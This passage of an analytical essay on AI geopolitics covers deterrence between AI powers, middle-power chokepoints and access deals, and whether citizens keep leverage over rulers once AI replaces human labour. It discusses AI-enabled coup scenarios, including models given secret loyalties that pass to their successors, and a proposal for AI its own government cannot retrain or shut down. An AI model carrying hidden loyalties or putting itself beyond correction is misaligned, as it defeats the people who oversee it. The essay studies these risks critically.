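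**Escalation.** In 2018 the United States said it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Wildeford and Delaney point out that Chinese leaders might therefore prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the danger comes from the race itself. A state that expects a rival to dominate it will think about attacking whether or not anyone has a doctrine, and MAIM at least offers it some steps short of war. That is fair, but announcing that data centres are legitimate targets could also make it easier to attack them, and a dispute over something else might prompt such an attack. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that an AI race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into war, and Delaney thinks strikes on American data centres would seem less outlandish once fighting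 over Taiwan had begun.

The most serious problem may be one raised by Iskander Rehman and his colleagues at RAND. A state that gives in to the threat loses its AI project, and a state that ignores it and suffers an attack also loses its AI project, so why give in? Let *m* be the chance that sabotage succeeds, *G* the value of dominance and *c* the cost of trying. Racing is worthwhile if

(1 − *m*) × *G* > *c*

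If dominance is worth 20 times the cost of trying for it, sabotage has to work more than 95% of the time to deter anyone. Nuclear retaliation can deter even when it is much less likely to succeed, because the attacker could lose its cities. A state whose AI project fails loses only money and time, unless the saboteur threatens something worse, which brings back the danger of war.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat is useful even against a state determined to race. The state would have to spend heavily to protect its project, which would slow the project down, and its refusal to negotiate would reveal its intentions. This argument supports MAIM as a way to buy time, but it doesn't show that the racing state would stop.

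### Chokepoints

Most states can't sabotage American data centres and survive the response. Davidson proposes a two-stage plan for middle powers, mainly liberal democracies with some influence over AI, such as Britain, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. First, they should keep as much economic and military leverage as possible while AI improves. Second, they should use that leverage to make sure that superintelligence, once built, refuses to help the United States or China crush them. Success at either stage would be enough. He advises nuclear powers such as Britain and France to keep a second-strike capability as well, mainly for bargaining.

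Davidson and Leicht advise middle powers against trying to build the most advanced models themselves, because these countries lack the energy, chips and talent. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) recommends four other routes: specialising in one part of the supply chain, aligning with a superpower, sharing resources with other countries, or hedging between suppliers.

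The best example of specialisation is ASML, a Dutch company and the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. Taiwan's TSMC, the largest contract chipmaker, is another example. Their governments could threaten to cut off the leader's supply, and Davidson thinks middle powers should even be prepared to supply China instead if the United States denies them frontier AI.

The threat of a stoppage is worth roughly what the stoppage would cost the leader each month, multiplied by the number of months needed to find a substitute. If a stoppage costs $50 billion a month and a substitute takes five years, the total is $3 trillion. If AI helps engineers build the substitute in six months, the total falls to $300 billion. The monthly cost could rise, since chips become more valuable as AI improves, so a chokepoint may become stronger before it weakens. But the leader can stockpile,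 and the chips it already owns keep working. Leicht expects the middle powers' bargaining position to worsen over time, so he wants them to negotiate early.

The US chokepoint on advanced chips suggests that substitutes can take a long time to develop. The United States began restricting China's access to these chips in 2022. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that four years later, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said China was ordering few of the chips it could still buy because it was developing its own, and that it was "probably many years behind". Bessent has an interest in saying so, but if a country as large as China needs more than four years, Dutch and Taiwanese leverage may last for some time too, unless AI greatly speeds up the development of substitutes.

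A state controls a chokepoint independently only if it can close it. ASML's most advanced machines depend on a light source made in California, and in 2019 the Dutch government held back an export licence for China under American pressure. Ownership can also change. Google bought the British AI company DeepMind in 2014 for over $500 million, a sale that Chatham House now considers a major strategic loss for Britain. A chokepoint can also make its owner a target, as in Taiwan's case.

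In a separate paper on AI for defence, Chatham House (2026) reports that more countries are trying to develop their own chokepoints. Few will succeed, because a component that several countries can supply isn't a chokepoint. Those countries could gain some leverage by acting together, so that the leader can't isolate any one of them. European Union members already share some computing facilities and rules, but they still depend heavily on American cloud companies.

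### Guaranteed access

Davidson also suggests that middle powers host secure data centres for AI companies in return for guaranteed access to the companies' best models. The companies might agree because having servers abroad would strengthen them in disputes with Washington. The United Arab Emirates has made a deal of this kind, offering money and energy and becoming the first foreign partner in Stargate, an American data-centre project. Chatham House describes the country as a valued partner of the United States rather than a vassal, but also calls aligning with a superpower a bet that it will remain willing and able to provide access.

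If the leader withdraws, the host country keeps the building and the chips but gets no new models or spare parts. It keeps the AI only if it has a copy that runs without permission from abroad. A freely downloadable model on a country's own chips is therefore self-held, while promised access to next year's model is granted. An old model may be enough to run hospitals and tax offices, but not to stop cyberattacks by a much newer one.

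A middle power might aim for enough AI to keep essential services going during a dispute. Leicht recommends buying enough computing power to run crucial systems at home and no more. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues similarly that middle powers can't match the United States or China across the whole industry and need enough capacity instead. Chatham House would add reserve funds and contracts with alternative suppliers so that a country can switch quickly. These measures reduce the harm from being denied access, but they don't do much about the leader's other ways of applying pressure.

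### A switch on the leader's data centres

A promise of access would be more reliable if the leader lost something by breaking it. Davidson proposes that allies that supply chips should demand a way to disable American data centres, to use if the United States cut off their access. He credits the idea to the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. A related idea is to put data centres where they are easy to attack, such as in space.

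The United States withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, and it could also get out of this arrangement. It could copy its models to a data centre without a switch, or find a way to block the signal. The allies would therefore need to inspect every large data centre, including any the United States had not declared.

Even a working switch might be hard to use, because the allies would be destroying computers that their own economies relied on, and the United States might retaliate. But a threat to destroy computers is far more believable than a threat to destroy cities, so a switch could help in disputes where nuclear weapons are useless. The leader has to grant the switch, but once it is installed, the allies partly hold it themselves. It would protect them best early on, while the leader still needed their chips and hadn't had time to work around it.

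### AI that refuses to subjugate

In the second stage of Davidson's plan, the leader builds superintelligence that will not attack other countries or interfere with their sovereignty, even if its own government orders it to. In return, other countries would cooperate with the leader and wouldn't threaten its data centres. The United States could still grow far richer than everyone else, and Davidson thinks the restriction might not be a large sacrifice, because seizing control of other nations isn't an important American goal.

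Delaney considers a version of this for reassuring China. The United States would write into its models' instructions that they must not help overthrow foreign governments, and that they must block attempts to build a new AI that lacks the same rule. Without the second rule, a government that disliked its AI's refusals could train a more obedient one.

The proposal is alarming because the protection is truly self-enforcing only if the United States cannot retrain the AI, switch it off, replace it or bomb the data centres it runs on. Davidson admits that this would mean permanently handing political and military power to AI, which might seem insane to Americans. If the AI turned out to have some other fault, nobody could correct it. If the United States keeps the ability to correct the AI, it can also remove the AI's refusal, which makes the refusal a granted floor.

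Other countries would have trouble checking any of this. Besides inspecting the training, they would need to know whether the American government and its other AI systems could defeat the one that refuses. Davidson compares this to predicting who would win a civil war. He expects the United States would hand over control gradually, with no clear moment when the handover became irreversible.

Someone would also have to decide what the AI should refuse. An invasion is easier to recognise than a series of small demands. Davidson's version would also allow the United States to outgrow every other country, so a state could keep its borders and government but still have to accept whatever terms of trade it was offered. He suggests also training the AI to guarantee other countries equal access, which would help but require the leading state to give up more.

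A weaker version may still be worth having. Davidson wants middle powers to start demanding immediately that the United States publish the instructions for AI used in its government, and that military AI obey international law. A government could change those rules, but doing so would take time, and other countries might notice.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

So far the two leading powers have agreed to talk and to warn each other of accidents. Their first talks on AI risk, in Switzerland in 2024, went badly. The Los Angeles Times reports that Chinese officials treated runaway AI as a theoretical worry and turned the discussion to American export controls. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said China naturally saw American proposals for limits as a trap. The alarm over Mythos in the spring of 2026 made both governments more interested.

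After President Trump met President Xi in Washington that September, the White House said a new "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Trump prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence", while the Chinese government calls the forum the AI Dialogue. In official statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), both countries committed to exchange views on risks and benefits and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. China's commerce ministry said the two sides had already held a first dialogue during trade talks earlier that month, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

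Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reports that in November Bessent said he also expected the two countries to share methods for testing advanced models before release. The incident channel still needs practical rules. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology, told VOA that each government would first have to make its companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on which ones to pass on.

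Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. By Bessent's account, they agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. This goes further than the 2024 agreement on nuclear weapons, but it restricts only who makes the decision, so a person can still approve a cyberattack on a weaker country. Bessent said the agreement wouldn't affect the competition for AI supremacy, and that American companies needed to keep their lead.

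None of these agreements limits how far either country can get ahead, or what it may demand of a third country. A broader agreement is unlikely soon. Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA* reports that Trump used his speech in Shenzhen to oppose any "globalist" regulation of AI. The middle powers would have to win such limits by bargaining while they still make things the United States and China need.

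## Would the same conditions protect citizens against their own rulers?

A government that wins its independence from a stronger country can still mistreat its own people. Citizens have no second-strike force, such as missile submarines, and their rulers usually have far more weapons than they do, so any floor of power citizens have must come from something else.

George Orwell's *You and the Atom Bomb*, published in October 1945, argued that cheap weapons help protect citizens against their rulers. Ages in which the best weapon is expensive tend to be despotic, he thought, while a cheap and simple weapon "gives claws to the weak". He classed tanks, battleships and bombers as tyrannical weapons, and muskets, rifles and hand grenades as democratic ones. He expected the atomic bomb to strengthen governments against their subjects because only three or four countries could afford to build one.

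He also predicted that two or three great powers would tacitly agree never to use the bomb on each other. Each would then be unconquerable from outside, and its people would lose any power to revolt. This possibility is awkward for supporters of minimum deterrence, because a floor that protects a state also protects whoever runs it. North Korea's warheads deter invasion, but they also deter anyone who might help North Koreans overthrow their government.

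### Do cheap weapons make people free?

Orwell admitted that his rule had exceptions, and there are many. Prussia, Russia and France had both flintlock muskets and absolute monarchs for most of the eighteenth century. Many Iraqi households kept guns under Saddam Hussein, who ruled for 24 years. After 1945 the leading weapons became more expensive than ever, but by 2000 the number of democracies had multiplied.

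Cheap weapons also help people who want to dominate their neighbours, and an expensive national army can protect voters from them. In September 1874 about 5,000 members of the White League, a white supremacist militia armed with rifles, overthrew Louisiana's elected government in New Orleans. President Grant sent federal troops, and the militia gave up the city. *The State, War-Making & Democratization in the United States* argues that American military power has often undermined democracy, but that federal force helped to extend it in the years after the Civil War and in the civil rights era.

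Duck of Minerva's *Guns and Genocide, version 96.12b* argues that a state's control over organised violence has given people in countries like Canada and France far more security than people had in Somalia in the early 1990s, but that the same control also lets a state kill on an unprecedented scale.

The number of people a ruler needs to operate weapons seems to matter more than the weapons' price, so Orwell may have focused on the wrong property. An Athenian warship was very expensive, but it needed about 170 rowers, many of them poor citizens. One Athenian critic of democracy conceded that the poor deserved their share of power because they rowed the ships. Muskets fit this as well, since a king who wanted a large army of musketeers had to recruit, feed and pay many men.

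Some advocates of gun rights still think that private weapons can restrain a government. The Independent Institute answers the objection that people with rifles can't stand up to an army with tanks and planes by arguing that recent history supports the American founders' view. Guerrillas did outlast much stronger armies in Vietnam and Afghanistan, but those were foreign armies, which could go home when the war was no longer worth fighting. A ruler who may lose his life if he loses power will usually fight longer.

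### Two kinds of danger

The political scientist Daniel Deudney explains better than Orwell why spreading weapons around isn't enough. In *Bounding Power* (2007), he developed "republican security theory", which treats violence between groups and violence by governments as parts of one problem. According to a summary published by the Carnegie Council, his three main terms are anarchy (the absence of authoritative order), hierarchy (order through subordination) and negarchy (order through mutual restraint).

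People who escape anarchy by setting up a ruler strong enough to protect them from each other have no protection from the ruler. Deudney proposes arranging power so that those who hold it restrain one another. In Theory Talks' *Theory Talk #60*, he adds that which arrangements work depends on the material setting, including technology. A constitution that restrained a government with muskets may therefore fail to restrain a government with autonomous drones.

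Deudney's example is the early United States, where the federal army was small and the states had their own militias. This arrangement protected the states from the federal government, but it did not protect the millions of people enslaved under southern state law, and it ended in a civil war.

### The power to refuse

Citizens have usually restrained their rulers by refusing to work for them. Rulers need soldiers to fight, police to make arrests, officials to keep records, and workers to produce goods and pay taxes. The 1991 coup against Gorbachev collapsed soon after officers of an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building.

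Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan counted campaigns to overthrow governments, expel occupiers or win independence between 1900 and 2006. About 53% of the largely nonviolent ones succeeded, compared with 26% of the violent ones. This shows that people without weapons have often had a lot of power. It doesn't prove that nonviolence works better than violence, because people may choose nonviolence when a government is already weak.

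Refusing to carry out a ruler's orders doesn't protect citizens when the ruler can find someone else to do it. In May 1989 the general commanding China's 38th Group Army refused to lead his troops against protesters in Beijing. The government replaced him, and in June the army cleared the streets, killing at least several hundred people.

Bahrain's monarchy survived mass protests in 2011 with money and forces that didn't depend on its citizens. By some estimates, more than 100,000 people marched against it, in a country with fewer than 600,000 citizens. But the monarchy got most of its revenue from oil and gas, had recruited many of its police and soldiers abroad, and brought in about 1,000 Saudi troops.

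Suppose a government has 200,000 soldiers and police, and a tenth of them would fire on a peaceful crowd. If the government needs 100,000 people willing to fire in order to hold the country, it will probably fall, because it has only 20,000. If machines do most of the work and it needs only 10,000, it has twice as many as it needs. The citizens have then lost their protection, even though the soldiers and police are no more willing to shoot.

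### How AI could remove the need

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe how citizens could suddenly lose this protection. They think AI could let a few people, or even one, seize power in a country that is now a democracy, and they describe three ways this might happen.

- A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that are loyal to him personally, so that nobody is left to refuse an illegal order.
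- Someone at an AI company could give its models a secret loyalty. If those models help to build their successors, they could pass the loyalty on, and a government might buy them for its army without knowing.
- A small group could have sole access to AI that is much better than anyone else's at planning, hacking or designing weapons.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a slower way for citizens to lose power, without anyone plotting to take it. The paper argues that states and economies serve people fairly well partly because they need people to run. Labour has earned around 60% of American national income for over a century. A government that depends on this income has reason to keep its people educated and productive, and often to give them a say.

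If AI does the work instead of people, the government can tax the profits of AI companies. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a government to rentier states, which live on oil money or similar income and can afford to ignore their citizens. Competition would also push governments toward replacing workers with AI, since a country that kept humans in every job might fall behind rivals that didn't.

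If workers produce a share *w* of national income and a share *x* of them strike, the country loses about *w* × *x* of its income. When *w* is 60% and half the workers strike, the loss is 30%, which few governments could survive for long. When *w* is 5%, the same strike reduces income by 2.5%, about as much as a mild recession.

This calculation leaves out bottlenecks. Someone has to maintain the machines, so a few thousand electricians and chip engineers might still be able to stop everything. But that would give power to the technicians rather than to citizens in general, and a ruler can afford to pay a few thousand people very well.

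Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that scenarios of gradual disempowerment describe how each loss of human influence leads to the next, but leave out the protests, strikes and new political movements that might reverse these losses. He expects outcomes to differ between countries with different institutions, and points out that many of the workers now at risk are skilled professionals who may organise well.

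Jedlička is probably right that people will resist, but resistance doesn't always work. His own example is the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812. The government sent thousands of troops against them and made machine-breaking punishable by death. Hollywood's writers did better in 2023, when they went on strike and won limits on studios' use of AI. But the studios still needed them, so his objection is strongest for the early years of automation.

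The military part of the argument is also speculative. Armies are slow to automate, and as *Democracy isn't ready for the AI revolution* acknowledges, autonomous weapons would still need supply chains and maintenance. A ruler who relied on them would also have to trust AI systems that might have faults or hidden loyalties. But a partly automated army would suffice if it were small enough to staff with people he trusts.

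### Refusal compared with a second strike

Like a nuclear force, refusal has to survive an attack, work when people call on it, and hurt enough to matter.

| | Second strike | Refusal while rulers need people | Refusal once AI does the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it survive an attack? | Yes, if some launchers stay hidden | Often, because a ruler who jails his workers loses their work | No, because he can jail them at little cost |
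| Who has to act? | A few leaders and crews | Thousands or millions of people | As many people, under closer surveillance |
| How much does it hurt? | It destroys cities | It can cut off income and protection | Very little |

Citizens also have to organise, which a government with a nuclear deterrent has already done. If 1,000 people protest and the police can arrest 500 of them, each protester has a 50% chance of going to jail. If 100,000 people come, the chance falls to 0.5%. Many people would therefore join a large protest but not a small one, and a ruler can stay in power by preventing protests from growing.

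Being in a large group protects people less if the government can identify them afterwards. It could use cameras and phone records to identify all 100,000, and although it couldn't jail that many, it could easily take away their jobs or freeze their bank accounts. *Democracy isn’t ready for the AI revolution* cites a 2019 survey that found 75 of 176 countries already using AI for surveillance. In the past, governments relied on people to watch and listen, and never had enough of them to follow everybody.

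Surveillance is even more dangerous for organisers. If each of 50 organisers has a 2% chance of exposing the group, by mistake or by informing on it, the group has a 36% chance of staying secret. If better surveillance raises each person's chance to 10%, the group's chance falls to 0.5%. Adding members makes it more likely that the police find everyone, unlike adding launchers to a nuclear force, which makes it more likely that some survive.

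AI could also help citizens by translating, spreading news or advising them on how to organise safely. But the government can probably afford much more computing power, and it may be able to switch off the services citizens rely on.

### Spreading defence without spreading attack

In *My techno-optimism* (2023), Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposed speeding up technologies that make it easier to protect people without giving anyone power over others. He calls this programme d/acc, where the *d* can stand for defensive, decentralised or democratic. His examples include air filters, early detection of new diseases, secure software, and tools that help people judge what is true. He points to Switzerland, whose mountains made it hard to conquer and may have helped its decentralised government last.

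Encryption is the best example of how little effort defence can take. Each bit added to a key doubles the work for an eavesdropper who tries every possible key, while the user hardly notices the difference. A machine that tried a billion billion keys a second would need more than ten trillion years to go through all the 128-bit keys. If the government's computers become a thousand times faster, ten more bits cancel the gain, so *F(s)* is almost flat here. But the police can still hack the phone or threaten its owner until he unlocks it.

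Other technologies favour the attacker, and spreading those could endanger everyone. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined a world in which anyone could make a nuclear bomb from simple materials. Suppose each person able to destroy a city has a one-in-a-million chance of doing so in a given year. The yearly risk is about one in 100,000 if nine people have this ability, and 63% if a million do. Orwell thought a bomb as cheap as a bicycle might end the police state, but might equally plunge the world back into barbarism.

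Defenders against engineered diseases would face a similar problem, because they have to prepare for every plausible germ, while an attacker can choose one they aren't ready for or release two at once. People who expect AI to make such weapons cheap therefore want a few governments to control the most capable systems. Bostrom considered surveillance of everyone as a possible safeguard, but it could stop citizens from organising against a bad ruler.

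Buterin's answer works where defensive tools are hard to turn into weapons. Giving everybody an air filter doesn't help anyone start a pandemic, and it gives governments one less reason to demand emergency powers. But a powerful AI model that can help design a vaccine may also help design a virus. Buterin's programme could protect private conversation and public health, which citizens need to organise, but it wouldn't make rulers depend on their citizens.

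### Threats citizens can't make

A group of citizens might try to replace its lost power with a weapon, such as a deadly virus that it promised to release if the government became a dictatorship. This would give the group something like a second strike, but the threat would be indefensible. The virus would mostly kill the people it was supposed to protect, and they would never have agreed to the threat. The group might also be wrong about what counts as a dictatorship, and nobody could vote the group out.

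Nuclear deterrence faces a version of this objection, since a state that threatens cities threatens children who have done nothing to it. Its defenders answer that the threat prevents a worse war and that no other protection is available. Even if that is a good answer for states, it doesn't apply to citizens, who live among the people they would be threatening. A ruler may also care less about those people than the citizens making the threat do, in which case the threat wouldn't deter the ruler.

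Refusing to work is a much more acceptable threat. It can hurt bystanders too, for example when nurses strike, but the strikers can limit the harm and go back to work as soon as the government gives way. Unfortunately, AI would weaken this kind of threat.

### Safe but without a say

Even a secure floor might give citizens only survival and some independence. If they had a reliable way to stop a ruler from killing them, taking their homes or interfering with their religion, he could still decide alone what the country builds, whom it fights and what its schools teach. The philosopher Philip Pettit argues that a slave with a kind master is still unfree, because the master could interfere whenever he liked. A floor rules out some kinds of interference but leaves the ruler free to interfere in everything else.

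Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder form of this, which they call relative disempowerment. People might be richer than ever and enjoy excellent public services, while AI systems made most of the decisions and elections changed very little. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) likewise describes a future in which people stay numerous and prosperous but permanently lose their influence over civilisation's direction. According to the paper, delegating decisions, which people do all the time, becomes dangerous when they can no longer take those decisions back.

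Citizens have a stronger claim to an equal say than states do. Norway doesn't expect as much influence over the world as China has, but a Norwegian can reasonably expect as many votes as the prime minister. A floor that would satisfy a small country may therefore be far too low for a citizen.

### What enforces the rules?

Many people would reply that citizens in a democracy don't rely on threats. They have elections, courts and a free press, and most will never need to defy a soldier. Bagg, in *Democracy and the Dispersion of Power*, defends democracy on these grounds, as the system hardest for one person, group or class to capture. *How to Count AIs* (2026) applies the same reasoning to AI, arguing that people will keep the power to vote and regulate, so they could ban AI from critical sectors or restrict growth among AI-run companies to those that have proved trustworthy.

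This is a good answer as long as those in power obey the laws that voters pass, but a court has no army to make them obey. In 1957 the governor of Arkansas used the state's National Guard to keep nine Black students out of a high school in Little Rock, despite a federal court order to admit them. They attended safely only after President Eisenhower sent about 1,000 soldiers. If Eisenhower had sided with the governor, the court could have done very little.

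In South Korea, the president himself broke the rules. On the night of 3 December 2024, Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent soldiers to the National Assembly. Crowds gathered outside, and 190 legislators got in and voted unanimously to end martial law. Some commanders later testified that they had been ordered to drag the legislators out. The soldiers mostly held back, and Yoon gave way within about six hours of the declaration.

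The constitution mattered that night because soldiers, legislators and protesters could all use it to judge whether the order was lawful, so they could all resist it without having planned to do so together. Institutions make refusal much easier to coordinate, but they still depend on people who can refuse. If Yoon had sent machines that obeyed only him, they might have emptied the chamber before the vote, and the protection would have been only a granted floor.

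A stronger enforcer isn't a complete solution either. In *Solving the Nuclear Dilemma*, Craig describes a similar dispute about how to prevent nuclear war. One school thinks only an authoritative world state could do it, while Deudney relies on mutual restraint and powerful arms control institutions. Inside a country, an authority strong enough to enforce all the rules is also strong enough to break them, so there is a good case for Deudney's approach.

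Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar suggest ways to apply it to AI. Developers could train military and government systems to refuse to help with a coup, and outside experts could check them for secret loyalties. The army could buy from several suppliers so that no single company controls all its systems. Legislatures and courts could have capable AI of their own to check what the executive is doing.

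These measures would partly replace soldiers who refuse orders with AI that refuses them. Soldiers decide for themselves whether to refuse, and a president can't retrain a whole army overnight, but he might be able to retrain its AI unless changing the system requires the consent of several people whose jobs don't depend on him.
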